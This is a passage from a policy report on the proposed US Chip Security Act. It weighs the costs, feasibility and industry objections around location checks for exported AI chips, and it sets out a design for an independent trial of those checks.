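Some of the missing experiments would still be cheap. If a researcher can rent a data-centre chip for $3 an hour, fingerprinting 2,450 chips for an hour each month over three years would cost about $265,000. A laboratory that destroyed 20 chips at $30,000 each to measure how hard it is to extract a key would spend $600,000 on hardware, and a sealed eight-chip server would need another $240,000 of chips. Together, the three experiments would cost about $1.1 million before salaries and laboratory equipment, or a quarter of one percent of what the administration requested for BIS in 2027.

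Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to these three tests. Researchers need a cloud company willing to identify the same physical chips every month and a chipmaker willing to let them publish a successful attack. By contrast, building a new counter or guarantee processor into an AI chip takes a chip company's engineers and a place in its production schedule. Governments could get more from a small budget by making access a condition of funding, for instance by paying only for attack tests whose results the laboratory can publish after the maker has had time to fix the flaw.

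### The dispute over requiring location checks now

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposes the Chip Security Act. In March 2026, according to Infobae, it called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. In a July 2025 letter, it and the technology lobby TechNet asked Congress for a review of feasibility and standards before any law. They warned in the letter, quoted by Transformer, that tracking could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals."

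When they introduced the bill, its sponsors said the technology already existed. They can point to Google's tracking and to the demonstration on H100s. Representative Foster also says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could comply, but he has nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop," which is a weaker claim than saying they already exist.

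Nvidia's recent actions have narrowed this part of the dispute. Martin reports that the company now describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify the location and identity of customers' products for export compliance, and will require many foreign cloud companies to use it. That makes it hard to argue that location reporting can't be done, though the association can fairly call its ability to catch people who cheat "untested".

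Timing was a stronger objection to the original bill, which allowed 180 days, because a major chip redesign takes two to three years. But the June 2026 text gives the department a year and doesn't direct it to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. A firmware check that takes six months could fit into that year if nothing went badly wrong. The taxonomy advises governments not to legislate as though mechanisms in its two lowest tiers already existed. By that standard, a law requiring protected operation counters would be premature, but software location checks are one tier higher.

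*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a more serious problem with the draft it examined, which didn't specify how to verify a chip's location once someone had compromised its protected environment, or what would happen to users who faked its signals. The June text lets the department require reports of tampering and spoofing, which helps after someone detects them, but officials still have to work out how to do that.

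Other opponents doubt that tracking is worth having even if it works. Industry executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* expect a mandate to discourage exports generally, and trade groups say it would shift sales to Chinese competitors. Infobae also reports Nvidia's October statement that diversion is tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. Even a perfect demonstration of the technology wouldn't resolve these objections, which are about costs and benefits. Fear of backdoors could also drive buyers away, even if the check is harmless.

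The evidence on direct costs somewhat favours the sponsors. According to the same report, Georgetown's CSET concluded in September that the ping was also the cheapest of the bill's options. This is plausible for a large fleet, since software can repeat a check on thousands of chips while an auditor has to travel. It is less clear that the ping would be cheapest for a company with eight chips and no staff to investigate a false alarm.

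### A trial that would settle most of it

According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade groups want location checks "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect but also oppose that deployment, which the Fund calls a Catch-22. The demand is partly reasonable, because a demonstration on a few H100s can't show how the checks would perform over poor connections in Hanoi. But the trade groups confuse the number of chips with the variety of sites, which matters more for measuring false alarms.

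An independent laboratory could run the trial in about six months of measurement:

1. It recruits 300 data centres outside the United States, many of them near borders and smuggling routes, with several generations of chips. Inspectors confirm where each site really is.
2. Before the first measurement, the laboratory, chipmakers and the Commerce Department agree on the time limits, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the attacks that count.
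3. Landmark servers time the chips' replies throughout the trial. With 300 sites, the researchers could put the failure rate below 1% if no honest site fails.
4. Without telling the verifiers, the laboratory stages 59 diversions. A server declared in Johor might really run in Taiwan, so the test wouldn't require an illegal export. If the system catches all 59, the researchers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of diversions of that kind.
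5. A separate team with full control of some servers tries to fake their locations. It reports how much each successful attack cost, and how much repeating it on another chip would cost.

Without agreed limits, each side could claim it had been proved right. If 10% of honest sites failed each month, officials would have to investigate 500 false alarms among 5,000 data centres, and the industry's complaint about the burden would seem justified. At 1%, there would be 50, which a small team could handle.

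The attack results should then determine what kind of mandate makes sense. If a change to the owner's software defeated the check on every chip at once, Congress would have good reason to rely on audits until the makers fixed the firmware. If each fake required extracting a key from a separate chip at a cost of thousands of dollars, the check would stop most commercial smugglers, though perhaps not a state laboratory. The sponsors would only need to show that breaking the system costs more than smugglers would earn by doing it.

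Congress could pass the Act first, and the trial could run during the year the department has to write its rule. Chipmakers would then have a reason to cooperate, since refusing would no longer delay the requirement. But officials with a legal deadline might accept a system that had done badly in the trial. The law could reduce that risk by making the ping compulsory only after the system met the agreed limits, with audits until then.

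A six-month trial cannot show whether buyers would turn to Huawei. Nvidia's own requirement may provide the first evidence, because foreign cloud companies will have to accept the tool or find other chips. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian hub, who worries that the new rules will slow business with honest, fully vetted customers. But he would adopt Fleet Intelligence "by all means" if it helped those customers get approval. His view suggests that buyers may tolerate tracking if it replaces some of the paperwork but resent it if it is added on top of the existing paperwork.
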